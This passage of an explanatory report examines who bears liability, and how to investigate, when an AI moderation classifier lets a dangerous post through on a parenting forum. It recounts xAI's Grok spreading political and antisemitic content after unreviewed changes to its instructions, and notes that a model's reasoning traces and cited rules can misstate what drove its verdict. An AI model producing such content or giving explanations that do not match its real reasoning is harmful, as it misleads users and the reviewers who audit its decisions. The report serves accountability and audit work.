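Licences usually leave the risk of a customer's policy with the customer. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies the software "as is" and makes users responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. It also excludes most liability for damage, as far as the law allows. A forum that downloaded the model would struggle to recover its losses from OpenAI under this licence, even if the model had failed to apply a clear exception in the forum's policy.

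Hosts can make contractual protection depend on particular settings. Microsoft customers, for example, can lose coverage under the company's copyright commitment if they turn off certain detectors. A customer should therefore check its contract as well as its test results before loosening a policy.

A contract binds only the companies that signed it. The new directive forbids any contractual limit on what a manufacturer owes the injured person. If a court holds the forum and the developer jointly liable for €200,000, they would normally split it equally between themselves, but a contract capping the developer's share at €10,000 would leave the forum to bear the other €190,000.

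| | Family receives | Forum finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | €200,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Valid cap | €200,000 | €190,000 | €10,000 |

The contract changes who ends up paying but not how much the family can claim. If the forum went bankrupt, the family could still collect the full €200,000 from the developer, which might never get any of it back.

National law decides whether such a cap is valid. The directive specifically allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover the cost from a small software company whose component it uses. A customer that accepts this clause from a small classifier developer should make sure its own insurance covers the developer's mistakes.

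### Changes to Grok's instructions and Meta's rules

No well-documented public case matches the parenting forum's failure exactly. The closest cases involve edits to written rules that people or AI systems then followed.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions on 14 May, directing it to give a particular answer on a political subject. The change had bypassed the company's normal review. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from editing them without review, and monitor its answers around the clock. It said the change violated its internal policies but did not name the person who made it.

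Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler in July. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model. The update had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, much as Wu and colleagues had removed sections of an advertising policy one at a time.

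The forum's classifier failed to apply part of its policy, while Grok seems to have followed its instructions too closely. A more faithful model would not have prevented either Grok incident, but a second person reading the edit might have. Grok's instructions also controlled what it wrote, whereas a classifier's policy controls what it blocks. xAI was responsible for the instructions, the model and the service, but the forum, its developer and its host could each blame another company.

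In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and said it would use automated enforcement mainly for serious violations. In April, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not disclosed whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess those effects and report on them publicly.

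The Board criticized Meta's choice of new rules and the way Meta introduced them, so its criticism would stand even if a classifier had enforced those rules perfectly. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove an individual post. Meta must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, so users harmed by a rule change can't rely on the Board to reverse it.

### Finding the cause of a wrong verdict

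To investigate the girl's injury, somebody has to recreate the decision. They need the post as the classifier received it, the exact policy text, the model version and settings, the verdict, the cited rules and the reviewer's decision. They can then change one element at a time.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version 14, same model | Unsafe | The edit changed the verdict |
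| Policy version 14, same model | Safe | The model already missed this kind of post |
| Policy version 15, earlier model | Unsafe | A model update contributed |
| Five people apply version 15 separately | All say unsafe | The classifier misapplied a clear rule |
| Five people apply version 15 separately | They disagree | The forum's wording was unclear |

Some models can give different verdicts on identical inputs, so the investigator should repeat each automated test. If the classifier passes the post in 12 of 20 runs under version 15 and 11 of 20 under version 14, the edit probably made little difference. With only one rerun of each version, the investigator could easily have concluded otherwise.

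These tests find a technical cause but don't settle who was at fault. Even if the classifier misapplied a clear exception, the forum still launched it without trying a single post that should have failed, which the forum's records of its pre-launch tests would show. A host that replaced the model without telling the forum would bear much more of the responsibility, because the forum's earlier tests would no longer apply.

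In its guide for policy writers, OpenAI recommends running every revised policy through the model before launch. It also warns that adding policies to a prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy. The forum should therefore rerun its tests for every rule, including rules it didn't edit. OpenAI also suggests comparing alternative definitions on live traffic. Live testing is reasonable for a spam rule, but a forum shouldn't discover that its medicine rule is too loose through harm to its users.

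OpenAI's sample output formats leave out information that this kind of investigation needs. The model returns the rule number if a post breaks the policy, but leaves the rule field empty if the post is allowed. The log for the dangerous post would therefore contain a "safe" verdict without the exception that produced it. A customer can fix this by asking the model to list every exception it applied, including for posts it allows.

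The guide also describes Osprey, a free rules engine from ROOST. Osprey logs which of its rules called the model, along with the policy category and rationale the model returned. An investigator would still need the model version and the policy text. A policy version number such as "version 15" is useful only if the forum has kept the text of that version.

Under the directive, the family has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but usually cannot sue more than ten years after the product entered the market. Logs that a host deletes after 30 days would no longer be available. Keeping every post for ten years would create privacy problems, but policy versions and invented test posts contain little or no personal data, so the forum can keep them for as long as a claim is possible.

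### A reasoning trace as evidence

The reviewer trusted a trace about the doctor's prescription. A lawyer might use the same trace to argue that the classifier had misread the exception. OpenAI's warning that traces can misstate the policy applies to both uses. The company did not directly optimize the content of the traces during training, because it wants to understand how the models reason about a policy.

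The trace is still useful because it suggests what to test. If it cites the exception, the investigator can delete the exception and run the post again, as in the experiments that remove one rule from a policy. If the verdict consistently changes to "unsafe", that is good evidence that the exception affected the original verdict. If the classifier still passes the post, the reason in the trace was wrong, and the forum should look for the problem elsewhere.

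A short rationale in the final output needs the same check. OpenAI's guide recommends asking for one that cites rule numbers, and says this makes the model reason more carefully. Rule numbers make a decision easier to audit, but the model writes the rationale too, and it can cite a real rule that had no effect on the verdict.

OpenAI intends raw traces for developers and safety staff, not for general users. A forum that pasted one into a statement of reasons could give a member an explanation based on a rule that doesn't exist. When a member disputes a removal, a reviewer should read the post and the policy before the verdict or the trace, and then base the written reason on the policy itself. The reviewer who left the dangerous post up would have been more likely to notice the words "give your daughter 10 ml too" if they had worked in that order.
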